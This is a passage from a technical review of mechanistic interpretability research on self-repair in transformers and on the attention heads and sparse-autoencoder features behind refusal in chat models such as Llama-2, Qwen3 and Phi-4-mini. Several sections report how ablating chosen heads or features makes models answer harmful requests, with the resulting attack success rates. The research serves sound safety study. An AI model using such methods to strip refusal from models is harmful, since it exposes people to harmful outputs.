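In their earlier example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

A researcher can interpret a negative self-repair score only by checking the sign of the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, the score is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and later components have undone part of the change. If a head has a direct effect of +0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.8, the score is −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, but later components have made the loss worse, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

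Each head matters for only a small share of tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% on which its direct effect was largest. On these tokens, later components partly repaired the loss of many heads in the later layers of every model family they tested. The repair varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head, from close to zero to more than the direct effect. When it exceeded the direct effect, removing a head that supported the correct token raised that token's logit. For some heads with large direct effects, there was no clear relation between the direct effect and the result of removing the head. They conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation or to follow simple rules.

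Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is manageable for researchers who only want to find the important components, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. An important head will still stand out even if ablation shows only half of its true effect. They add that repair can be complete on a narrow task, and that heads near the cut-off for importance may be misclassified. Refusing harmful requests is itself a fairly narrow task, so the 5% loss in the two-name task may be more relevant to refusal research than the average over general text.

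The definition also covers only what a head adds directly to the output logits, which limits its use for studying refusal. A head that detects harmful content and passes the result to later layers may have almost no direct effect, so there is no loss of direct effect to repair. If another head took over the detection, the logit would barely change and the self-repair score would be about zero.

### How the final normalisation repairs a loss

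In the Pythia models, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so no head or MLP layer comes after the last layer's heads. Yet the total effect of removing a last-layer head was often smaller than the head's direct effect. Only the final normalisation could have caused this difference.

Rushing and Nanda derived the size of this effect in a few steps. Let x be the final residual stream, w the vector for the token of interest and S the scale by which the normalisation divides, so that

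logit = (w · x) / S

Ablating a last-layer head changes x by some amount Δc, and the scale becomes S′. The new logit is

logit′ = (w · x) / S′ + (w · Δc) / S′

Researchers measure direct effects on the old scale, so the change in the head's direct effect is ΔDE = (w · Δc) / S. Multiplying and dividing both terms by S gives

logit′ = (S/S′) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Subtracting the original logit gives the formula used in the previous section:

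change = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 6, the ablation removes a direct effect of 1, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.05. The first term is 0.05 · 6 = 0.30 and the second is 1.05 · (−1) = −1.05, so the logit falls by 0.75 instead of 1. Self-repair is 0.25, even though no head or neuron has changed its output. Subtracting ΔDE from both sides shows where the 0.25 comes from:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) · (logit + ΔDE)

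The normalisation scales up the logit that remains after the removal (5 in this case), so a small change of scale can repair a considerable part of the loss if the original logit was large.

| Ratio S/S′ | New logit | Change in the logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.75 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 1.00 | 5.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 1.02 | 5.10 | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1.05 | 5.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.20 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
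| 1.30 | 6.50 | +0.50 | 1.50 |

The repair is complete when the residual stream was 1.20 times as long before the ablation as after it, and above that ratio it overshoots. Rushing and Nanda saw the correct token's logit rise when they zero-ablated a last-layer head that supported it. Zero ablation shortens the residual stream most reliably. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 on all tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm scale fixed.

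For refusal, the same algebra implies that this kind of repair is limited. Applied to the refusal margin, it gives

new margin = (S/S′) · (margin + ΔDE)

S and S′ are both positive, so the final normalisation can change the size of the remaining margin but not its sign. If removing a head takes away more than the whole margin, rescaling will not bring the refusal back. Rescaling can make the head look less important on a graded measure, but it does not explain why a model still opens its reply with a refusal. This limit applies only to the final normalisation, because earlier layers also normalise their input, which can change what they compute.

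Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for around 30% of the direct effect, averaged over many layers, but they present the figure as a rough indication that the mechanism exists. Because the ratios for individual tokens included extreme values, they averaged over only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects, and set ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 100% to 100%. Restricting the tokens favours those on which they expect normalisation to matter most, and limiting the ratios hides tokens on which it made the loss worse.

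They also call the figure a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and the total repair is 0.6, of which normalisation provides 0.3, then normalisation's contribution equals 30% of the direct effect and 50% of the repair. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they audited to normalisation. They studied true-or-false judgements and swapped in activations from closely matched prompts. These activations probably change the length of the residual stream less than activations from unrelated text do, which may explain part of the gap.

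### Neurons that stop opposing

McGrath and colleagues found erasure in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. Like heads 10.7 and 11.10, these neurons lower the logit of a token that earlier components support. When a researcher removes one of those components, the neurons lower the logit less. Rushing and Nanda call this form of self-repair anti-erasure.

When a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M was removed, the neuron that repaired most on each token had usually opposed the correct token in the intact model and opposed it less after the removal. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always supported that token. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

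Choosing the most responsive neuron separately for each token favours large values, because the maximum over thousands of small random changes is always positive. Rushing and Nanda found that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer hardly responded, while the other 40% made small changes in both directions that largely cancelled out. The top few neurons could therefore contribute more repair than the whole layer.

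The responsible neurons also differed between prompts. No neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens where the last layer repaired most. Researchers therefore can't rely on a short list of neurons found on one set of prompts to switch off anti-erasure on another. Holding all later neurons at their intact values avoids this problem but also blocks every other response to the ablation.

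Anti-erasure and backups can also occur in the same experiment. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of how compression damages models, describes an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten heads that retrieve information from the context, one after another. It reports that the backups' response grew with each removal while copy suppression fell almost to zero.

### Why models repair themselves

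Models don't lose attention heads in normal use, so the capacity to compensate for such a loss seems like a waste of parameters. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned it from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. McGrath and colleagues reject this explanation because they found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout. Their result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair of head 9.9 increased as a model received further training on the two-name task. It offers dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit as possible causes.

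McGrath and colleagues propose an alternative explanation for self-repair, which they call natural dropout and describe as conjecture. If training occasionally breaks a component by accident, a network with backups would recover better, so training would favour backups. Testing this would require detecting when components break during training and checking whether backups form afterwards.

Self-repair could also be a side effect of something else. This is clearly true of the final normalisation, which would rescale the residual stream whatever the model had learned. It is probably true of copy suppression as well, because suppressing a repeated token is useful in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They mention three reasons such heads might form: to limit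 overconfidence, to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or to offset a bias towards repeating the current token that arises when a model uses the same matrix to read and write tokens. The last reason can't fully explain copy suppression, since a weaker form also occurs in Pythia models, which do not share that matrix and were trained without dropout. The confidence result doesn't establish why these heads form either, because a head's effect in the finished model may differ from the reason it formed.

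Rushing and Nanda add that some apparent repair may be an artifact of the intervention, since ablation can put a model into states that no real text would produce. This would explain the noise and overshooting better than it would explain the more orderly behaviour of the backup name movers.

To explain backup heads, Rushing and Nanda favour a hypothesis they call iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. Under this hypothesis, backups are ordinary heads that usually do little because an earlier head has already done the work. Suppose an early layer writes a signal that a name needs copying, and several later heads can copy it. The first of these heads to read the signal copies the name, which also marks the copying as done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal remains and the next capable head copies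 the name instead.

The backup name movers also copy names in other kinds of text, which suggests that they do more than fill in for missing heads. Wang and colleagues had thought it unlikely that training would preserve perfectly redundant parts, and expected redundancy to show up mainly when researchers examine a small slice of what a model does. When Rushing and Nanda fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to copy names, which shows that both kinds of head can respond to the same signal. However, this swap is equivalent to zeroing every head and MLP layer between the name movers and the backups, which is a much cruder intervention than removing three heads.

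Their most direct evidence concerns heads that react to their own output. They added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium back into the residual stream that the head reads. The head's direct effect fell, and it fell further when they scaled up the added output. This fits the hypothesis that the output includes a signal that the work is done. But other heads wrote more in response, and some did a mixture of both, which the hypothesis does not obviously predict.

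There is also evidence against iterative inference as a general account. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that repair does not seem to follow the loss of two common kinds of head, those that copy information from the previous token and those that continue a repeated sequence. They suggest that later layers may depend on these basic operations everywhere, so no other head ever does the job. The heads that steer attention away from "John" are also a problem for the hypothesis, because they depend on a chain of earlier heads that has to run in a fixed order, which later layers cannot easily repeat. If the same holds for refusal, backups should be more common for simple steps, such as adding a refusal signal once the model has detected harm, than for the detection itself.

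## Attention heads and refusal: single removals against joint ones

Studies that remove attention heads from chat models have reached different conclusions about whether any single head matters for refusal. In one model, disabling one of 1,024 heads led the model to answer most harmful requests. In another, ablating a single head changed one reply in 33, and refusal fell sharply only when heads from several layers were ablated together. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers choose a head, how they disable it and what they measure afterwards.

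### One head in Llama-2

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, searched Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5 for heads that refusal depends on. Both chat models are built on the same base model and have 32 layers of 32 heads. The team estimated that ablating each head in turn and generating full replies would take about 850 hours on a GPU, so they devised a score that needs no full replies and takes 6 hours.

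The score, called Ships, compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after an ablation. With p(t) for the probability of token t in the intact model and p′(t) for its probability without head h,

Ships(request, h) = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / p′(t)), over all tokens t

The Ships score is 0 if the ablation changes nothing. If "I" and "Sure" were the only possible tokens and the ablation lowered the probability of "I" from 95% to 60%, the score would be 0.33. The score doesn't record which token gains the lost probability, so an ablation that produces nonsense can score as high as one that produces compliance. Zhou and colleagues assume that a departure from the usual refusal is a move towards compliance.

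For each harmful request, they ablated the head with the highest score and generated a 128-token reply. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful reply, rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2 and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna, averaged over three sets of requests. One head holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters.

Choosing the most disruptive of 1,024 heads separately for every request favours large effects. A second version of the score instead selects one head for a whole set of requests, by measuring how far each ablation turns the main directions of the final layer's activations. Ablating the head selected this way raised the attack success rate in Llama-2 by 0.63 on one set and 0.58 on another, so the selection per request can't explain the result. Zhou and colleagues also ablated each of the 1,024 heads alone and found that most ablations had a negligible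 effect on the attack success rate. Ablating head 2.26, which is close to the start of the model, did the most damage.

### Uniform attention and a silenced head

An attention head assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, then adds up vectors computed from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Zhou and colleagues disabled these two steps separately. Their first method, which they call undifferentiated attention, multiplies the numbers that determine the weights by a value close to zero. This makes all the weights equal, so at the twentieth token the head gives 5% to each of the twenty tokens. On the phishing request, the head can no longer concentrate on "tricks" or "password", but it still writes a vector of roughly normal size. Their second method keeps the weights and shrinks the head's output almost to zero, which is close to ordinary zero ablation.

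The table gives the change in Llama-2's attack success rate on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, as the number of ablated heads grows.

| Heads ablated | Uniform attention, same heads for all requests | Output near zero, same heads for all requests | Uniform attention, heads chosen per request | Output near zero, heads chosen per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.58 | −0.01 | +0.62 | +0.03 |
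| 2 | +0.65 | 0.00 | +0.46 | +0.18 |
| 3 | +0.68 | −0.01 | +0.39 | +0.41 |
| 4 | +0.62 | 0.00 | +0.52 | +0.45 |
| 5 | +0.63 | 0.00 | +0.52 | +0.44 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the contrast between the first two columns that these heads extract information the model needs to recognise a harmful request. But reducing a head's output to zero also deletes that information, and Llama-2 still refused, so the model's need for it can't explain the whole effect of uniform attention.

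Other components may compensate for a missing signal but not for a misleading one. A head with uniform attention outputs information averaged over the request's tokens, which later layers may process as they would a harmless request. Li and Janson call this kind of damage spoofing, and uniform attention is probably a case of it. Alternatively, the two methods may have affected different heads, since the ten highest-scoring heads under one hardly overlapped with the ten under the other. Replacing head 2.26's output with its output on a matched harmless request would help decide between these explanations, because the replacement would be an output the model produces on real text.

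The last column gives the study's clearest comparison of single and joint removal. Silencing one head per request raised the attack success rate by 0.03, and silencing three raised it by 0.41. If the effects simply added up, silencing three heads would have raised it by about 0.09. Backups that compensate for a single lost head could explain the excess, but so could three separate losses that together push the refusal margin below zero. The attack success rate is based only on the finished reply, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

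Zhou and colleagues suggest that a head's influence may persist after its ablation because language models have many redundant parameters, so researchers may mistake some safety heads for unimportant ones. They didn't test this by measuring how other heads respond. When they removed more than about three heads together, the models sometimes wrote meaningless strings. These count as failed attacks, so removing a larger group can appear to damage refusal less than removing a smaller one.

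Zhou and colleagues replaced only the chat model's attention parameters with those of the base model, which has had no safety training. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the chat model. The heads must therefore have supplied usable information before safety training, and the changes that produce refusal are probably mostly elsewhere, for instance in the MLP layers. Head 2.26 seems more likely to supply input for refusal than to compute it.

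### A gate with a small direct effect

Frank studied how a model that has detected a sensitive topic comes to respond differently, and proposed a sequence of heads. An early head, called the gate, influences whether later heads start pushing towards refusal. These later heads, called amplifiers, strengthen the push. The main example is Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 1,152 attention heads, which Frank tested on questions about Chinese politics. For instance, the question "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" is paired with the same question about Vladimir Putin.

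In the first of three steps in the search for the gate, Frank ranked all 1,152 heads by direct effect on 24 pairs of questions. Head 35.25 came first, and head 17.17, later identified as the gate, came 149th. On a larger set of 120 pairs, the gate fell to 292nd and contributed less than 1% of the total. The ranking is sensitive to the choice of prompts, but the gate's low rank does not depend on which refusal and answer tokens are compared. It ranked between 277th and 314th under four related definitions.

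In the second step, Frank weakened each candidate head along the direction that separates sensitive from ordinary prompts and measured how much more probable the ordinary answer became. Weakening head 22.7 had the largest effect and closed 8.8% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. Head 17.17 ranked sixth, at 1.8%.

In the third step, Frank tested the ten strongest heads from the second step by interchange. On 120 pairs, head 17.17 had the highest combined score for necessity (1.13% of the gap) and sufficiency (0.34%). To check this against chance, Frank randomly reversed the signs of the effects for each pair and recomputed the combined score 10,000 times. No random score reached the observed one, even when Frank used the highest score among the ten heads each time.

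The effect is real but small, since swapping the head closes only about 1% of the gap. Interchange changed the head's rank much more than its apparent size. The other 1,142 heads were not tested by interchange, so one of them may be a stronger gate. In Llama-3.3-70B, for example, two ways of choosing candidates picked different heads, 77.47 and 26.40, and 26.40 had higher necessity but slightly negative sufficiency.

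Direct effect is misleading here because it counts only what each head adds directly to the output. Suppose a gate adds 0.02 directly to the refusal margin and also writes a signal that three later heads use. Each later head adds 1 to the margin, and 0.2 of that depends on the gate. Removing the gate lowers the margin by 0.02 + 3 · 0.2 = 0.62, which is 31 times the gate's direct effect. A ranking by direct effect still places the gate far below the three heads that depend on it.

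The attention patterns fit this account. Head 17.17 attends mostly to the word that makes a question sensitive, but on the matched questions it attends to punctuation. The signal that distinguishes the two kinds of question arises in layers 15 and 16, just before the gate. The amplifiers attend mainly to formatting and position tokens, so they presumably pick up a signal that earlier heads have moved there.

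The experiment gives limited evidence about refusal for two reasons. An automated count found that Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 political questions, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. The same count classed 84 replies as factual and 23 as evasive or slanted, so the interchange score, an average over all 120 pairs, mostly reflects questions that the model answered. Attention heads are also only part of the mechanism. MLP layers supply about 23% of the direct effect on these questions and about 61% on sets focused on one topic. In a related interchange test, the strongest MLP layers had a necessity of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with roughly 2 for the gate.

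### What the later heads do when the gate is gone

Frank next set the gate's output to zero and remeasured the direct effects of selected later heads. He repeated this in two other models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, where the strongest candidates were heads 13.7 and 13.2. The table sums the changes he reports for heads whose effects clearly fell and gives the increase for the one head in each model whose effect rose. Values are in logits, averaged over 120 pairs.

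| Model | Gate | Later heads that weakened | Sum of the falls | Rise in one other later head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.17 | 5 of 6 | 0.060 | 0.018 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13.7 | 3 of 5 | 0.596 | 0.060 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.2 | 2 of 3 | 0.015 | 0.003 |

Most of the tested heads therefore did the opposite of self-repair, losing part of their own contribution when the gate was removed, as the amplifier account predicts. The head whose contribution rose offset about 31% of the combined fall in Qwen, 10% in Phi and 23% in Gemma. These rises could come from backup heads, from heads that now suppress refusal less, or from the final normalisation.

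Frank's Gemma results allow a rough check on the effect of normalisation, because they include two heads from layers before the gate, and these heads can't respond to its removal. Their measured direct effects still changed, by −0.0010 and +0.0004, because the ablation altered the final normalisation scale. The later heads' effects changed more, so rescaling probably isn't the main cause of those changes, although a head with a larger output also shifts more when the scale changes. Frank measured only a few selected heads, so the results don't show how much the other heads and the MLP layers compensated.

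Ablating any head might weaken later heads to some extent. In an exploratory control with 20 pairs, Frank removed ten random heads at similar depths in Qwen, one at a time. These removals reduced the later heads' contributions by 3.91% on average and 7.66% at most, compared with 10.51% for the gate. The gate's effect was larger than any of these, but the average random removal had more than a third of that effect.

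### From internal effects to written replies

To test whether these internal changes affect what a model writes, Frank ablated six sets of heads in Phi-4-mini, including an empty set that left the model intact, and generated replies to 120 harmful requests under each condition. Two volunteers who didn't know the conditions labelled 33 replies from each as refusals or not. They agreed on 194 of the 198, and a third volunteer settled the other four. The table gives the number of refusals for each condition.

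| Heads ablated in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | |
| The gate, 13.7 | 32 | −3.0 (−15.3 to +7.7) |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 | −9.1 (−23.6 to +2.9) |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 | −9.1 (−23.6 to +2.9) |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 | −75.8 (−87.2 to −56.0) |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 | −57.6 (−72.8 to −37.8) |

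The effect of ablating ten heads across layers is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among requests with labelled replies both before and after, the ablation turned 11 of 15 refusals into non-refusals and no non-refusals into refusals. The smaller ablations are inconclusive. With 33 replies per condition, the results for the two single-layer groups are consistent with no effect, but also with a drop in refusals of more than 20 percentage points.

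Removing the ten-head group reduced refusal more than removing the group of 26, but the difference was only six replies, which could easily arise by chance in samples this small. If the difference is real, it suggests that the choice of heads matters more than their number. The larger group may include heads that oppose refusal, so removing them would partly cancel the loss of refusal.

Small losses from single removals and a large loss from joint removal are compatible with distributed encoding, with backups, and with an insensitive measure applied to heads whose losses simply add. As in the earlier toy cases, we can't tell these apart from a refusal rate that starts at 100%. The labels also record only whether a reply is a refusal, so a garbled reply would count as a non-refusal. The table doesn't include an ablation of ten random heads from several layers, which would show how much general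 damage removing that many heads does.

Another experiment on Phi-4-mini suggests that heads are interchangeable. Frank rewrote harmful requests in a letter-substitution cipher, which the model tried to decode instead of refusing. He then replaced the gate's activation in this run with its activation from the plain version of the same request. An automated classifier counted 58 refusals among 120 replies, up from 0. Restoring the gate's signal therefore had a large effect, although removing the gate from the plain requests had eliminated only one refusal in 33. An OR gate would behave this way, but so would an additive mechanism whose margin under the cipher was only slightly below zero. The same test on Qwen produced 0 refusals out of 120, even with ten heads, but that model refused few of the plain questions, so there was little to restore.

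A change inside the model may not change its reply. Swapping the gate closed 8.45% of the gap in Gemma, more than in Phi (3.37%) or Qwen. Yet when Frank intervened on all the identified bands of heads in Gemma together, refusals fell only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, according to an automated count. The small logit changes in later heads help explain this. Zeroing Gemma's gate changed no tested head's direct effect by more than 0.01 logits, and a drop of that size multiplies the odds of a refusing token by about 0.99. If the intact model favors refusal by several logits, that margin has to shrink by hundreds of times as much before the first word changes. The intervention on all the bands was broader, but it evidently didn't eliminate the margin either.

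Frank's internal measure, the shift in activations along a direction separating harmful from ordinary prompts, also did not predict which replies would change in Phi. The shift correlated with refusal at 0.43 across all conditions, but at −0.09 within conditions, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.22. The measure reflects the difference between strong and weak ablations but does little to predict how an ablation affects an individual request.

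The study's only author funded it himself, used volunteer labellers, and has released the code and data. The human labels cover only a subset of the 720 replies. He chose the subset after the first volunteer had attempted 320 replies, without looking at the labels or the text of the replies, but this was not his original design. Sample size also affected which heads he found. In one Llama model, the leading candidate was head 13.18 with 16 pairs of prompts and head 27.1 with 120 pairs.

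### Why the single-head results disagree

The findings that one head in Llama-2 can undo most refusals and that one head in Phi hardly matters conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues got the large effect in Llama-2 by making a head's attention uniform. When they reduced the output of dataset-level heads to near zero, the attack success rate in Llama-2 didn't change, even with five heads. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, removed every attention head of a 1.5-billion-parameter model one at a time and found no effect on refusal. The paper attributes this to redundancy, although a large refusal margin would give the same result. Deleting a single head therefore seems to have little effect on whether a model refuses, and the large effect appears when a head still produces output but the output is wrong.

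This explanation doesn't cover the joint removals. In Llama-2, silencing the same five heads for all requests did nothing, but the attack success rate rose by 0.44 when Zhou and colleagues chose five heads for each request. In Phi, ablating the same ten heads for all requests removed most refusals. One difference is how the heads were selected. The dataset-level search in Llama-2 favours heads that turn the final activations the most, which may not be the change that matters for refusal. The models and the measures also differ, because a reply that neither refuses nor contains anything harmful would lower Frank's count of refusals without raising an attack success rate.

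No study has yet applied uniform attention, zeroing and interchange to the same heads in the same model while recording both the refusal margin and the replies. Such an experiment would separate the effect of the ablation method from that of the model. Repeating it with later components held at their intact values would show how far repair explains the small effect of zeroing.

### Single heads in larger models

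If refusal is spread over more heads in larger models, single removals should have smaller effects there. Frank compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, using the same procedure and 120 prompt pairs for each. The second column of the table shows the largest effect of weakening any one head, measured as the ordinary answer's gain in log-probability per token. The third shows the interchange necessity of the selected candidate, and the fourth shows its position as a share of the model's depth.

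| Smaller and larger model | Largest single-head effect | Interchange necessity | Depth of the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015, then 0.129 | 8.4%, then 1.9% | 50%, then 90% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137, then 0.105 | 1.1%, then 3.2% | 47%, then 88% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422, then 0.083 | 3.4%, then 2.6% | 33%, then 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906, then 0.016 | 2.4%, then 1.3% | 89%, then 99% |

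The largest single-head effect shrank from the smaller to the larger model in every pair, by a factor of 1.3 in Qwen3 and about 57 in Qwen2.5. Distributed encoding would produce this pattern, but backups would also reduce the effect of weakening one head. Larger models also have more heads, so each may hold a smaller share even if the mechanism is otherwise the same. Interchange necessity shrank in three pairs and nearly tripled in Qwen3. The two measures select the same heads only in the smaller Gemma and Phi models and in Qwen3-32B.

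The procedure may be less suitable for the larger models. It weakens each head along one direction, estimated separately for each model, and a worse estimate would make every head look less important. Frank presents the comparison as specific to this procedure. He didn't zero the candidate heads to see whether later heads depend on them, either in these larger models or in five others that he screened without a matching smaller or larger model in the deeper analysis. The candidates are also much deeper in the larger models. A head at 99% of a model's depth has almost no later heads to influence, so it can hardly be a gate in the same sense as Qwen3-8B's.

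### Heads that support refusal and heads that suppress it

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, offer another way to find the heads involved in refusal. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, studied Qwen3-4B, whose prompt contains an empty reasoning section when its written reasoning is switched off. They looked for heads that attend strongly to this section when the model processes a harmful request, and found the most influential ones in the lower layers.

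The researchers then ablated these heads as a group and, for comparison, ablated random heads. They measured the effect with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether it will refuse. The probe's refusal score fell further after the targeted ablation than after the random one. This makes general damage a less likely explanation and supports the view that the group as a whole contributes to refusal. It doesn't show how much each head contributes or whether the model's written replies changed.

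Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found attention heads that work against refusal. They trained a probe on 256 examples to predict refusal and applied it to every token of a model's reasoning about harmful requests. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning section. Models that reliably refused showed little or no drop.

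To find its source, they took each head's output at the position of the drop and fed it to the probe alone, with all the other heads in the layer set to zero. With W for the probe's weights, b for a constant and Δh for what the head adds to the residual stream, the head's score is

score = W · Δh + b

Yin and colleagues found that a small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative scores, and they call these refusal suppression heads. They silenced the most negative ones together, adjusting the remaining output to keep its length stable so that the text wouldn't break down. With 3% of heads silenced, the attack success rate fell below 10%. With 10% silenced, the probe's refusal score more than doubled, but they didn't generate replies at that level because removing so many heads can make the text break down.

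Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, gave harmful replies to about 31% and 32% of the JailbreakBench requests when intact, so removing a head that opposes refusal could visibly raise their refusal rate. Phi-4-mini already refused every request in Frank's test, so removing such a head could raise the margin but not the refusal rate.

Heads that push against refusal may also be common in models that refuse reliably. In an analysis of the heads most sensitive to the cipher, Frank found one group that pushes towards refusal and another that pushes against it. Across prompts, the outputs of the leading heads in the two groups had a correlation of −0.86, so the opposition tended to be stronger when the push towards refusal was stronger. This pattern would appear if the second group responds to the first and offsets it, or if both groups respond independently to the same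 harmful content. Weakening the first group in steps while measuring the second would distinguish these explanations.

Yin and colleagues score each head by its direct effect on the probe, so a head that triggers the suppression through later heads would score near zero. The ranking that put Qwen's gate at 292nd has the same limitation. They also note that ablation has limits as a safety measure, because models repair themselves and a head's output may serve other tasks. They cite Rushing and Nanda on self-repair but did not measure it in their own models. If it occurs there, some suppression probably survived the ablation, much as head 11.10 in GPT-2 small suppresses copying more strongly once head 10.7 is gone. Their figures would then understate how much the suppressing heads lower refusal in the intact models.

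## Refusal features that stay silent until others are removed

When Frank removed the gate head from each of his three models, one later head in each added slightly more to refusal, which is weak evidence for backups. Work on features gives more direct evidence. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) removed features from two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-IT, until the models answered harmful requests. Many of the features they had to remove were inactive in the intact model. They interpret these as backups that switch on when other features are removed. The features do switch on, but in Llama mostly at a position where the model has not yet processed the request.

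### A search that can find inactive features

Prakash and colleagues used published sparse autoencoders for the residual stream, from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) for Llama and *Gemma Scope* (2024) for Gemma. They searched for features separately on each of 861 harmful prompts.

The researchers first computed a refusal direction and collected the features in each layer whose directions were most similar to it. They ablated ten features per layer, then twenty, and so on, until the model gave a harmful reply. This selection does not depend on whether a feature is active on the prompt, so inactive features can become candidates.

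They then pruned the candidates in random blocks of five. They restored one block while the remaining candidates stayed ablated, and measured how much this changed the probability of "I" as the first token:

Δ = |P − P′| / P

Here P is the probability before the block is restored and P′ the probability afterwards. They kept the block if Δ exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.8. Like the search by Gong and colleagues, this method can find dormant backups. However, Δ is a relative change, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% gives Δ = 1, which exceeds every threshold. One important feature can also cause four irrelevant ones in the same block to be kept, although requiring features to survive three random runs makes this less likely.

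In the last stage they looked for further features with a factorization machine, a model that predicts whether a prompt is harmful from the feature strengths xᵢ and from their products:

prediction = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ) xᵢxⱼ, with the last sum over all pairs

The factorization machine gives each feature a list vᵢ of 20 learned numbers and weights each pair of features by the dot product of their lists. Prakash and colleagues added active features whose lists resembled those of the features already found. The Llama set grew from 110 features to 556, but the share of prompts with a harmful reply fell from 70% to 57%, which they attribute to the absence of the silent features. Ablating the features found with a purely linear model worked on only 101 Llama prompts, which they take as evidence that refusal features interact. But the factorization machine learned to separate harmful from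 harmless prompts, so its pair weights describe which combinations of features indicate harm, not whether one feature compensates for another.

### Inactive features that the ablation needs

Between the second and third stages, Prakash and colleagues found that about two thirds of the critical features were inactive on the prompts they had been selected for.

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Critical features after pruning | 110 | 2,538 |
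| Of these, inactive on the prompts concerned | 77 | 1,656 |
| Prompts with a harmful reply, all critical features ablated | about 600 of 861 | about 280 of 861 |
| The same, with the silent features left alone | 372 | 103 |
| The same, with equally many random active features ablated instead | 0 | 5 |

Ablating a silent feature in the intact model changes nothing, because its strength is already zero. Leaving it out of a larger ablation can matter only if it would become active when the other features are ablated. Prakash and colleagues call this the only plausible explanation, and their reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Ablating a silent feature along with the active ones holds it at zero, which is Gong and colleagues' freezing test. Ablating only the active features removed refusal on 372 Llama prompts, compared with about 600 when the silent features were ablated too, so the response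 of the silent features preserved refusal on about 230 prompts.

The result concerns the silent features as a group, so it doesn't establish that each of the 77 matters. Some may also have been active on the reply instead of the prompt, in which case no backup is needed to explain them. Prakash and colleagues describe a follow-up step in which they ablated only the silent features and discarded the prompts on which this had no effect. This suggests that some of the features were active, since ablating features that were inactive throughout should have no effect on any prompt.

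For the remaining prompts, they ablated the active features and recorded where the silent ones became active. In Llama, 74% became active on system tokens, the fixed tokens that the chat format adds around a request. About 97% of these were active on the begin-of-text token, which opens every input. In Gemma, activity was spread over many tokens, with the largest share, 16%, on the begin-of-text token.

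### Why the begin-of-text token is a strange place for a backup

Attention heads at the begin-of-text token have no earlier tokens to attend to, so the activation there is the same for a phishing request and a cake recipe. It can change only if the ablation itself alters that position. The silent Llama features that become active there therefore cannot be responding to harmful content or to the loss of a signal about it.

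Features that fire on the first token may affect the reply, because later tokens attend heavily to that token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction holds 97% of the variance in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% once they exclude the first position, where activations are very large. When they removed the direction from the output of one early MLP layer, the model's loss on ordinary text rose from 2.60 to 10.91. Removing a random direction left the loss unchanged. Disturbing the first position can therefore damage the model's predictions for all later tokens, whatever the request.

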